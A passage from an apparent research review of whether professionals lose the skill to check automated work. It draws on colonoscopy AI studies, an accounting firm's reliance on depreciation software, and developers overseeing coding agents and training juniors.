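Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose it in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people who over-rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. The cause makes no difference to a patient with a missed adenoma, but it affects the remedy, because doctors who have forgotten what to look for need training, and those who have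 stopped looking carefully need a reason to look.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, offered a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can count on the software to spot growths may spend less effort scanning each frame, and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. Their unaided detection rate would then fall while other parts of the examination improved. Nobody measured those other parts in Poland, so this remains a possibility. In a reply printed alongside the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori described their own work as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

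### Norwegian doctors after the AI was gone

Mori also worked on the next major study, which did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, they measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure stands in for the adenoma detection rate and needs no laboratory analysis.

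The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. None of these differences is statistically significant. The seven less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. Almost none of their gain remained once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. The unadjusted rates show over half of it remaining, but the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the group's last 476 colonoscopies, which pushed up the average.

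Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because they measured unaided performance at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. So AI may weaken a doctor's searching only while the doctor keeps using it, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

The Norwegian results do not really test this explanation, because the experienced doctors may never have relied on the software. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and people are unlikely to lose a skill to a tool they ignore. Pedersen and colleagues mention that experienced doctors may be averse to such software, and that some found its sound signal disturbing. The results also don't rule out a moderate loss, since the experienced group's confidence interval is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points after AI.

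*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study. The review noted that seasonal variation or changes in the patients could instead explain that study's result.

### Misled in the moment

A doctor can also do worse *while* using AI, which is a different problem. For example, a radiologist who is about to call a mammogram normal might change the reading because the software marked a harmless spot. This is automation bias. It isn't evidence of skill loss, because the same radiologist might read the same image correctly without the software.

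In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022), endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was on. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov say that the endoscopists in this experiment also mistook normal bowel wall for polyps more often with AI, and conclude that doctors using the software wait for its cues when they should be searching systematically. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a mammography experiment by Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), which tested for a "safety-net effect", in which people search an image less thoroughly because they expect software to catch what they miss.

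Experiments like these compare performance with and without AI over a short period, so they cannot show skill loss. But the short-term effect could contribute to it. A doctor who searches less whenever the software is on gets less practice at searching, and may keep making shorter eye movements on days when it is off. This is one plausible explanation for what happened in Poland, but nobody recorded the Polish doctors' eye movements.

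Some people may accept wrong advice without believing it. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, pointed out that a doctor who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing can feel safer. More skill would not help a doctor who already knows the software is wrong.

### Worry is a poor guide

Many clinicians worry about losing skills to AI. Ipsos surveyed 203 American doctors and 152 nurses about AI in March 2026, as described in Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 77% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses were concerned about deskilling from over-reliance on AI. So were 68% of patients, though few of them have probably had much chance to see how well their doctors work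 without it. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* reports that 88% of physicians in a survey were at least mildly apprehensive about deskilling, and that 76% of clinicians said AI improved their ability to care for patients.

These figures are evidence of what clinicians fear, but none of the surveys tested anyone's skills. People can worry about losing a skill they still have, or lose one without worrying, as a group of accountants in northern Europe did.

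### The accountants who forgot

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm of nearly 1,000 employees, which they call AccComp. Part of its work was managing records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery. This is harder than it sounds because a company may write off the same asset at different speeds in its own accounts and its tax return.

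Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000. It writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, while the tax rules let it deduct 25% of the remaining value each year. In the first year it deducts €25,000 on its tax return, €15,000 more than in its accounts. In the second year it deducts €18,750, and the accumulated difference grows to €23,750. Someone has to record this difference every year for every asset. Otherwise the books stop matching, and the error is hard to trace several years later.

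In 2008 AccComp bought a program, called FAMSyst in the study, that did all of this. It followed programmed rules and was not a modern AI system. Accountants entered an asset's price and a depreciation method, and the program calculated the differences and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. The program could also explain its calculations, and it came with vendor training and updates when the law changed. AccComp made one accountant the "key user", who attended outside training and was supposed to pass the knowledge on.

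The program worked extremely well, and that turned out to be the difficulty. "There was no danger, because it worked," said Sue, an accountant with 15 years at the firm. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe three things that the accountants gradually stopped doing:

- They stopped following the calculations. They rarely opened the explanation function, which their team leader later regretted.
- They stopped keeping up with the rules. Amy, another accountant, often tuned out during internal training because the program had already taken care of the content.
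- They stopped checking the results. They sent reports to the tax agency without examining them, and when the agency had questions, Mary copied and pasted the answers that the program suggested.

Each of these lapses made the others more likely. An accountant who no longer knows the rules cannot check a report properly, and without checking reports is unlikely to discover what they have forgotten. The work would also have become harder to do by hand, giving accountants another reason to leave it to the program. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues model this as a loop in which reliance leads to complacency, complacency reduces attention, and skill declines.

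The paper also describes a second loop, at the level of the firm. The program saved time and caused no visible trouble, so managers saw no reason to enforce the training. They encouraged the other accountants to attend outside courses but didn't require it, and never assessed anyone's knowledge of fixed assets. By then most of the firm's expertise was in the program and the key user.

In 2015 senior managers replaced several systems, including FAMSyst, with a single one that had no special functions for fixed assets. They did not realise how much FAMSyst did. The key user disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later the tax agency and clients began asking why balance sheets didn't match. It emerged that nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the accountants hadn't known they needed to be calculated. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where certain figures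 in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report.

AccComp had to bring in consultants from the program's vendor to repair the accounts. The accountants then worked backwards from old records to see how FAMSyst had calculated its figures, studied the tax rules, and wrote their own manuals. This time managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The skill was recoverable, but recovering it took well over a year and depended on outside experts who still had it.

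The seven years before the withdrawal are more troubling for oversight than the crisis. The accountants were legally responsible for those reports but probably could not have found a serious error in them. The program apparently made very few, so the accountants' lack of skill did no harm, and people outside the firm would have seen what looked like successful human oversight.

The evidence is all testimony. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues held 25 interviews with 16 people, mostly after the event, and only four of the employees had experienced the loss themselves. Nobody tested the employees' skills before, during or after it. The case also seems to mix skill loss with people never learning the skills in the first place. Sue had known the work well before FAMSyst, but Amy and Mary joined the department around the time it arrived and never learned the finer points. The researchers came across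 the case by accident while studying automation more generally, and a firm whose staff had kept their skills would have had no crisis to tell them about.

### The theory of technology dominance

In 1998, the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton predicted something like this in their theory of technology dominance, which concerns "intelligent decision aids", programs that help a professional reach a judgement. As Rinta-Kahila and colleagues summarise the theory, people come to rely heavily on such a program when the task is complex, when they know the program well, and when it seems to suit the way they think. The program then takes over the detailed work that builds and maintains their expertise, so the expertise fades, even in experienced auditors.

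AccComp fits this description closely. The task was complicated, the accountants used the program for years, and its report looked exactly like the form they had to submit. Under this theory, giving professionals a better tool might make the problem worse, because they will rely on a program that suits them.

Researchers have tested parts of the theory separately. Hampton (2005) examined what makes people rely on a decision aid. Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008) studied declarative knowledge (the facts and rules a person can state) among long-term users of audit software, and McCall, Arnold and Sutton (2008) studied how people acquire it when using a knowledge management system. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues take this research to suggest that heavy reliance can erode skill, but note that only a few studies have examined that step, and that most treated it as a one-way effect of the task or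 the user's perceptions. The evidence is therefore stronger for the theory's account of who relies on software than for its account of what happens to them over the years.

### Can professionals learn from AI and keep the gain?

The best evidence that they can comes from Japan. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a single centre over three years, half of them with AI and half without. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53. Like the Polish doctors, they worked both with and without AI, because the centre had put the software in half of its examination rooms.

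After AI was introduced, Japanese doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% got better at finding adenomas even without it. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change in their unaided work. This is nearly the reverse of the Polish pattern, in which detection rates fell the most at the two centres where they had been highest. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, could explain some of the Polish fall. It would also have lowered the best Japanese doctors' rates, so their improvement is a little more impressive than it looks.

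The improvement may still have had nothing to do with AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors can improve through three years of ordinary practice, and the study had no group that never used the software. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called the findings reassuring but noted that developers of the AI system were on the research team. The Japanese researchers themselves claimed only "possible skill transfer" in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026). *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) also reports better later performance by endoscopists who had first trained with AI, but it followed only six.

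Doctors might learn from a polyp detector even though users did not learn from FAMSyst. A reasonable explanation is that endoscopists with AI still search the bowel themselves, so a box around a growth they had overlooked corrects them immediately. FAMSyst's users made no attempt of their own that its answer could correct. If this is right, learning depends on whether people form a judgement before or alongside the software, and not on how much they use it.

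Like FAMSyst, most AI agents return finished work. The accounting case is therefore probably more relevant to overseeing agents than the colonoscopy studies are, even though those studies contain the only direct measurements and the evidence from the accounting case comes from a few people's memories.

| Study | Who | Exposure | What was measured unaided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced endoscopists, Poland | About three months, with AI on some days only | Colonoscopies with at least one adenoma found, while AI use continued on other days | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
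| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced endoscopists, Norway | About 180 colonoscopies each with AI | Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more found, after AI use ended | 28.3% before, 27.2% after; no significant change |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced endoscopists, Norway | About 90 colonoscopies each with AI | The same | 31.9% before, 36.3% after; no significant change |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53 endoscopists, Japan | Up to three years, with AI in half the rooms | Trend in adenoma detection, while AI use continued in other rooms | Improved for doctors with high initial rates, unchanged for the rest |
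| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | Accountants at one firm, four of whom described losing skill | Seven years of a rule-based program | Nothing tested; interviews about work after the program's withdrawal | Staff could not do the task at first, then partly recovered |

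## Do people who direct coding agents stay able to check them?

Like the accountants at AccComp, software developers now hand over whole tasks and get back finished work, but the system they use is much less predictable. They also have more experience supervising AI agents than anyone else. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's Claude models, and almost half of those actions were in software engineering. If overseeing agents erodes the ability to check them, the first signs should probably appear among developers.

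### What the developer still does

A developer who uses a coding agent mostly writes instructions. Some instructions apply to every task and go in a file that describes the project, lists the code libraries to avoid and names what the agent must never delete. Others apply to a single task and often take the form of a plan that the developer and the agent draft together. When they can't get the plan right, some developers write the few crucial lines of code themselves and let the agent build the rest around them.

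The agent then reads the existing code, edits files, and runs commands and tests until it finishes or asks a question. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of work lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Afterwards the developer looks at a "diff", which shows the lines the agent added and removed. The developer either sends the work back or submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main program.

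In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers direct coding agents for about 40 minutes each on their own projects, such as fixing order bugs in a trading system, and then asked them to draw how they supervise. Sheridan's older account of supervisory control, based on systems such as autopilots and industrial robots, had five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Park and colleagues found seven: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets (guidance the developer can reuse). Review presumably needs its own stage because a coding agent chooses its own method, and somebody has to check that choice. Developers probably get most of their remaining practice at writing code from manual fixes. Developers on Reddit also described passing some of the supervision to other agents, which saves effort but gives them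 less practice at checking.

### Shortcuts in checking

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most had programmed for at least seven years. The developers set limits for their agents beforehand, planned with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched an agent while it worked. The researchers suspect that this was because the developers gave agents small tasks, which the agents finished quickly.

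Even reviewing the results took more time than many of the developers wanted to spend. One way they shortened the review was to check the plan and, if it looked right, assume that the agent had followed it. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. Checking a plan takes knowledge of software design, so these developers were still using their expertise. But another interviewee, who had adopted detailed written specifications to avoid watching every step, described agents that made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one. Checking the plan can't reveal that fault, because the agent departs from the plan afterwards.

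Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but the agent's code gives it only on orders above £50. Tests with orders of £40 and £60 will pass. Only a test at exactly £50 exposes the fault, and if the agent wrote that test too, it may have made the same mistake in the expected result.

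One interviewee argued that people could stop reading agents' code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests. That seems right in principle, but they would then need the skill to judge the tests, and developers often have the agent write those too. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes experienced developers on having agents write tests. One of them, Steinberger, wrote that "AI generally is bad at writing good tests", but that asking for tests is still likely to uncover a bug.

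The other two shortcuts were skimming and trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." The developer had taken the time to review the code, but a newcomer to Go can judge little more than whether it looks plausible. The developer lacked domain competence but had not lost a skill.

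Some of the difficulty came from not having written the code. One developer spent quite a while working out how the agent's code was organised just to change a font size. A skilled programmer would have the same trouble with a stranger's code, so this is closer to the out-of-the-loop problem than to skill loss.

Mitchell and colleagues cite these interviews as evidence that people's ability to oversee agents diminishes. (Passi is an author of both papers.) The interviews can't show a decline, because the developers were interviewed only once and may have skimmed their colleagues' code in the same way before agents existed. Not all of them took shortcuts. One developer approved every line, arguing that in serious engineering someone has to know exactly what each line does. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, so their habits may partly be those of one company.

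*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports more reassuring findings from the same year, based on observing 13 experienced developers and surveying 99. The developers didn't always read the code, but they ran only a few tasks at a time and kept agents away from complex work and core business logic. That restraint may not have lasted. At the software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), about 90% of pull requests carried an AI label by April 2026.

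### What Anthropic's engineers said about their skills

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Many felt that their skills had broadened. An engineer who normally worked on code that users don't see built a complex user interface that surprised the company's designers, and another took on database work that they would once have been "scared to touch". Some of this breadth may depend on the AI. In Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the information scientist Kevin Crowston describes people who perform well because they are "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing them.

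Some employees worried about the depth of their knowledge. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of documentation and code that doesn't help solve it but does show how the system works. When Claude goes straight to the bug, the engineer doesn't learn this. One employee used to explore every setting of a new tool, but now asked AI how to use it and felt less expert as a result.

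Anthropic calls the consequence a "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes the coding skills that may fade if people rely on it too much. One employee was less worried about their own ability to program than about fading skills making it harder to use AI safely. A security engineer said it took experience to see the problem with one solution Claude had proposed, which was "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a talented junior engineer might suggest.

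This is Bainbridge's argument applied to code, and the staff disagreed about whether it described them. Some said AI still made them think problems through. One was sure their own skills were atrophying but expected them to come back if needed. Another thought worrying about getting rusty made sense only if programming would someday go back to how it was before AI. But an overseer may still need the skill to check code even if nobody programs by hand again. To stay sharp, some engineers occasionally did tasks themselves that they knew Claude could handle.

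Staff also consulted one another less. One employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, although they got better answers and learned faster. Senior engineers may therefore have fewer chances to notice what a junior has misunderstood.

These findings are all self-reports, given without anonymity to an employer that sells the tool. People with strong opinions were probably more likely to reply. The respondents were describing Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which are now far out of date, and more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Developers can also badly misjudge how AI affects them. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a trial by Becker and colleagues (2025) in which experienced developers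 took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. People who misjudge their speed by that much may also overestimate or underestimate their skill.

### Complacency or better-aimed attention?

Usage records avoid some of these problems. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work), compared with 5% for new users.

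Anthropic thinks these two changes together show a shift in strategy, though the first on its own looks like complacency. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. On this reading, people learn from experience where to direct their attention and stop wasting it on harmless steps.

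Experienced users may still be complacent, because they leave 91% of turns uninterrupted and nobody knows how many of those contain faults. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with faults. The most common reason Anthropic identified was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but people also stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they already had what they needed (7%). People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed experienced users, who rarely watched their agents.

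How often people interrupt a coding agent doesn't show whether they can still check its work. In an invented example, two developers each oversee 100 runs, ten of which contain a serious fault, and each interrupts nine runs. The first stops eight of the faulty runs and the second stops only one, so the first is a far better overseer despite their identical interruption rates. Within Anthropic, human interventions fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on users' hardest tasks doubled. Both sensible and complacent overseers would have intervened less as the agent improved.

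Agents can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This makes the overseer's job easier, but only for problems the agent recognises.

### More output than anyone can read

By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Managing agents, which includes monitoring them and building tools to track them, had grown from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions. Agents spent about 80% of the time in those sessions waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

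Wilmers and colleagues also estimated that non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the weekly hours by department: 12 in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so 424 hours corresponds to about 6.4 million words. An engineer reading for 40 hours a week would get through less than a tenth of that.

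Nobody needs to read all of that, because much of an agent's output is intermediate work. But 250 words a minute is a reading speed for ordinary prose, and checking code takes longer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays outside researchers' doubts about Anthropic's motives for the report, since the company was about to list on the stock market. Anthropic had reason to advertise how much work its agents do, but less reason to reveal that its staff can't read it.

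An overseer who has too little time can look just like one who has too little skill. If the overseer examines a random part of the work, then

share of faults caught = share of work examined × share of faults recognised in that work

Suppose an expert recognises 90% of the faults in the work they examine, but has time to examine only 10% of it. They would catch 9% of all faults. So would a weaker overseer who recognises 30% and examines 30%. A firm that sees only the missed faults might send both for training. But training the expert to recognise every fault would raise the share caught to only 10%, while doubling the expert's time would raise it to 18%. In practice, experts also choose better places to look and read faster, so skill can make up for some of the missing time.

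Agents give the people directing them little help in choosing what needs attention. An Anthropic engineer compared agents to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. The company's hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, relative to technical expertise in a particular field. That makes sense if attention is scarce, but the security engineer's example suggests that good judgement about code depends on knowing a lot about it.

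Reviewers came under similar pressure at the company that He and colleagues studied. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company had roughly reached its goal and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. This could mean that they no longer understood what they were approving, but people with twice the work would probably comment less even if their skill hadn't changed. The automated reviewers may also have already made the obvious comments.

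The company did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, or need more fixes after accepting them. Engineers at Anthropic also deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than people's, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the October report. This is the best evidence that thinner review has not let a larger share of bad code through. But with twice as many changes, the same rate still means about twice as many bad ones. People also reverse a change only after they notice a problem, and a shop could wrongly charge delivery on £50 orders for months before anybody complained.

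### The missing test

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested professional developers unaided after a long period of using agents. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to an analysis by Anthropic, but without such a test nobody can say whether developers have lost skill. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, counts at least three empirical studies of skill atrophy. But the evidence it describes includes a study of dependence on AI among 1,032 university students and a warning from Anthropic about junior engineers who never develop the skills, neither of which measures skill loss in professional developers.

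Studies that have followed developers over time measured how their work changed, not whether they became better or worse at programming. Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers and found that AI users wrote much more code and also deleted much more. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) tracked how professional engineers experienced their work, and most felt that they spent less time writing code, with a modest shift towards checking it.

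The closest study to the missing test is *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), a one-session experiment in which 54 computer science students were asked to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code, mostly from memory, and had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help.

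The agent's users built the game faster and more accurately than chatbot users, but understood their code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations (conventionally a large difference). They still did slightly better at adding features, apparently because they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how well the first version worked, the agent's users did worse. That adjustment is open to question, because chatbot users who built a good first version may have been unusually able. Students who already knew more about web programming understood their code better in both groups. Students who pasted in the task description or accepted edits automatically tended to understand it less.

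One session is too short for anyone to lose a skill, so this experiment tests understanding of a particular piece of code. That understanding also matters to an overseer, but a developer can regain it by studying the code. The Anthropic experiment that Scientific American describes tested what engineers learned from a new task, so it is a study of skill formation.

*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* also reports a result by Sankaranarayanan (2026) that comes closer to measuring how people work without AI. People who had built software with unrestricted AI failed 77% of later maintenance tasks when they had to work without it, compared with 39% for people whose use of AI had been more structured. This suggests that how people use AI matters a great deal, but since both groups had used it, the comparison doesn't show how well they would have done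 if they never had.

Researchers could fill the gap by following the same people before, during and after their use of AI, as Pedersen and colleagues did with endoscopists in Norway. They could also plant known faults in code and give some reviewers as much time as they wanted. If experienced agent users caught the faults when they had enough time, their problem at work would be the amount of code waiting for review. If they still missed faults that they used to catch, they would have lost skill.

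## Where will future overseers learn the work?

Most people who direct coding agents today learned to program by writing programs. Someone who joins a software company now may direct agents from the first week and never learn that way. A refresher course can't help someone who never had the skill, and failure to learn a skill may be harder to fix than loss of one. AccComp's accountants recovered their skill with help from consultants who still had it, but a profession whose newcomers never learn will eventually run out of such consultants. Bainbridge had a similar worry about the operators who would come after the first generation.

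### Surgical trainees and the robot

Trainee surgeons traditionally learn by taking part in operations and doing a little more each time. Matt Beane, who studies technology management at the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent two years studying how surgical robots affected this training. For *Shadow Learning* (Beane, 2019), he compared robotic with traditional open surgery at five hospitals, then interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 other leading teaching hospitals. According to his own account, reposted in SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), he watched 94 operations lasting 478 hours in total.

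A surgical robot makes no decisions; a surgeon steers its arms from a console. Open surgery needs more than one pair of hands, and the extra pair usually belongs to a trainee. The robot lets one surgeon do most of the procedure alone, as Beane explained on Robohub, so trainees lost their reason to take part. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, "get ten to twenty times less practice," Beane told UC Santa Barbara. This could happen without any hospital having to decide to train its surgeons less, because handing the controls to a beginner makes an operation slower and perhaps riskier, and the robot let senior surgeons avoid doing so.

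A small minority of trainees learned robotic surgery anyway. Some had started on it in medical school, and their general education suffered. They spent hundreds of extra hours on simulators and recordings of operations, and found ways to struggle through parts of live operations with little expert supervision. Beane calls this "shadow learning" because it meant "breaking and bending rules", as he says in a talk transcribed on Amara. A hospital could hardly adopt it as a training programme, because the trainees specialised too early and their barely supervised practice put patients at some risk.

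Beane's early fieldwork covered only one make of robot, mostly in urology, and he relied on senior surgeons to say which trainees were good. Still, the mechanism could easily apply to AI agents, which also let an experienced person finish a job without a junior's help. Agents are worse for learners in that a junior sitting next to somebody who directs one sees only an instruction and then a finished file, while a trainee in a robotic operation can at least watch an expert operate. But practice is safer, since a junior accountant can work on last year's books without hurting anybody, provided an employer is willing to pay for the time.

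### Learning with an assistant

A junior who does get to do the work will probably do it with AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how this affects learning. They asked 52 developers to complete a programming task with Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. Trio lets a program do other work while it waits, for instance for a file to download. Half the developers, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. All of them took a quiz afterwards.

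Developers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, where the research took place. They finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. This is worrying because overseeing a coding agent is so similar to debugging.

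The likely reason is that the developers without AI had more to debug. PPC Land reported that they ran into three times as many errors, including errors specific to Trio that matched topics on the quiz. According to The Decoder, dealing with these errors apparently helped them understand the library's main concepts. Novices who get working code from an assistant run into fewer errors, so they get less practice at working out what went wrong.

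Some developers had the assistant write the code and then checked that they understood it. They averaged 86% on the quiz, well above the group without AI, and took 24 minutes, about as long as everyone else. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who checked may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Engineer's Codex points out that only 26 people had AI. They used it in several different ways, so the 86% average comes from very few people. The quiz also came right after one short task, so it didn't measure the effect of a year of such work.

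*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, which avoided self-selection by assigning nearly 1,000 high-school students to different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. One group had an open chatbot based on the language model GPT-4, another had a version set up as a tutor that guided them through the steps, and a third had no AI. All of them then took an exam without help.

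During practice, students with the open chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, students who had practised with the open chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. They had relied on the chatbot too heavily, often copying its answers. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm, but the tutor seems to have added little to learning, since its users did not clearly outscore the students without AI on the exam.

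Anyone who had seen only the practice scores would have ranked the students with no AI last. An employer who judges juniors by what they produce with AI sees only the equivalent of those scores. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the same point about statistics on AI use. Usage records cover enormous numbers of people, but they show how people use the skills they have, not whether they are gaining new ones. Controlled experiments measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper argues that current records would be a poor way to detect AI eroding learning across the economy, not that this is already happening.

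### Customer-support staff who kept their gains

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) offers more hopeful evidence from a study of more than 5,000 customer-support staff. An AI system read each customer chat and suggested replies, which staff could send, edit or ignore. With its help, staff resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and the newer and less skilled gained the most. When the system occasionally went down, people who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it, so at least part of the improvement came from their own skill. Those who had followed the suggestions more closely seem to have kept more of the improvement.

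That last detail fits poorly with the simplest explanation of the other results, that people learn only if they attempt an answer before they see one. The colonoscopy studies fitted this explanation fairly well, but the support staff saw the suggestion first. They still had to read the customer's problem and decide whether the suggestion suited it, and they could see from the customer's next message whether it had worked. They also had many similar conversations. Under those conditions, a suggested reply can act as a worked example. A student who copies the answer to a maths problem gets no such feedback, and the next problem may need a different method.

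The studies also tested different skills. People can learn by imitation how to calm an angry customer or what to ask first about a failed login. Finding the cause of an unfamiliar bug is harder to learn that way. The outages showed that staff could answer customers faster by themselves, but nobody tested whether they could spot a bad suggestion. The debugging quiz is probably the better guide to oversight, even though far fewer people took it.

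A newcomer may well learn from AI that helps with each step, provided the newcomer does the rest of the work and soon finds out how it went. Agents tend to take away both the work and the feedback. If an agent handled whole support chats and passed on only the ones it couldn't resolve, a new employee would see few ordinary conversations and start with the hardest.

Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought they learned less deeply through AI than through reading, research, and trial and error. One said that "without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well." In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues about syntax or which library to choose. They still asked about the project's conventions, business rules, and overall design. That could be a better use of a senior's time, and those subjects matter a great deal for overseeing agents.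 But overseers also need to know why a project's code fails, and a junior could learn its conventions without learning that.

A survey of engineers, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), found that they read documentation less often when they program with AI. It describes engineers who learn fewer programming languages, or learn them more superficially, and get better at designing software and directing agents. It doesn't show what else they are learning. Like the interviews, the survey records what people believe about their work, and developers have been badly wrong before about how AI affects them.

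### Fewer places for beginners

Someone who can't get a junior job can't learn on the job, with or without AI. In a study of Anthropic's workforce, Wilmers and colleagues found that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% by mid-2026. Among all technical staff, the share fell from 21% to 14%. In the company's April 2026 survey, quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), about one in three managers in machine learning and one in five in software engineering said AI had led them to cut back on hiring. The number of junior staff also grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work.

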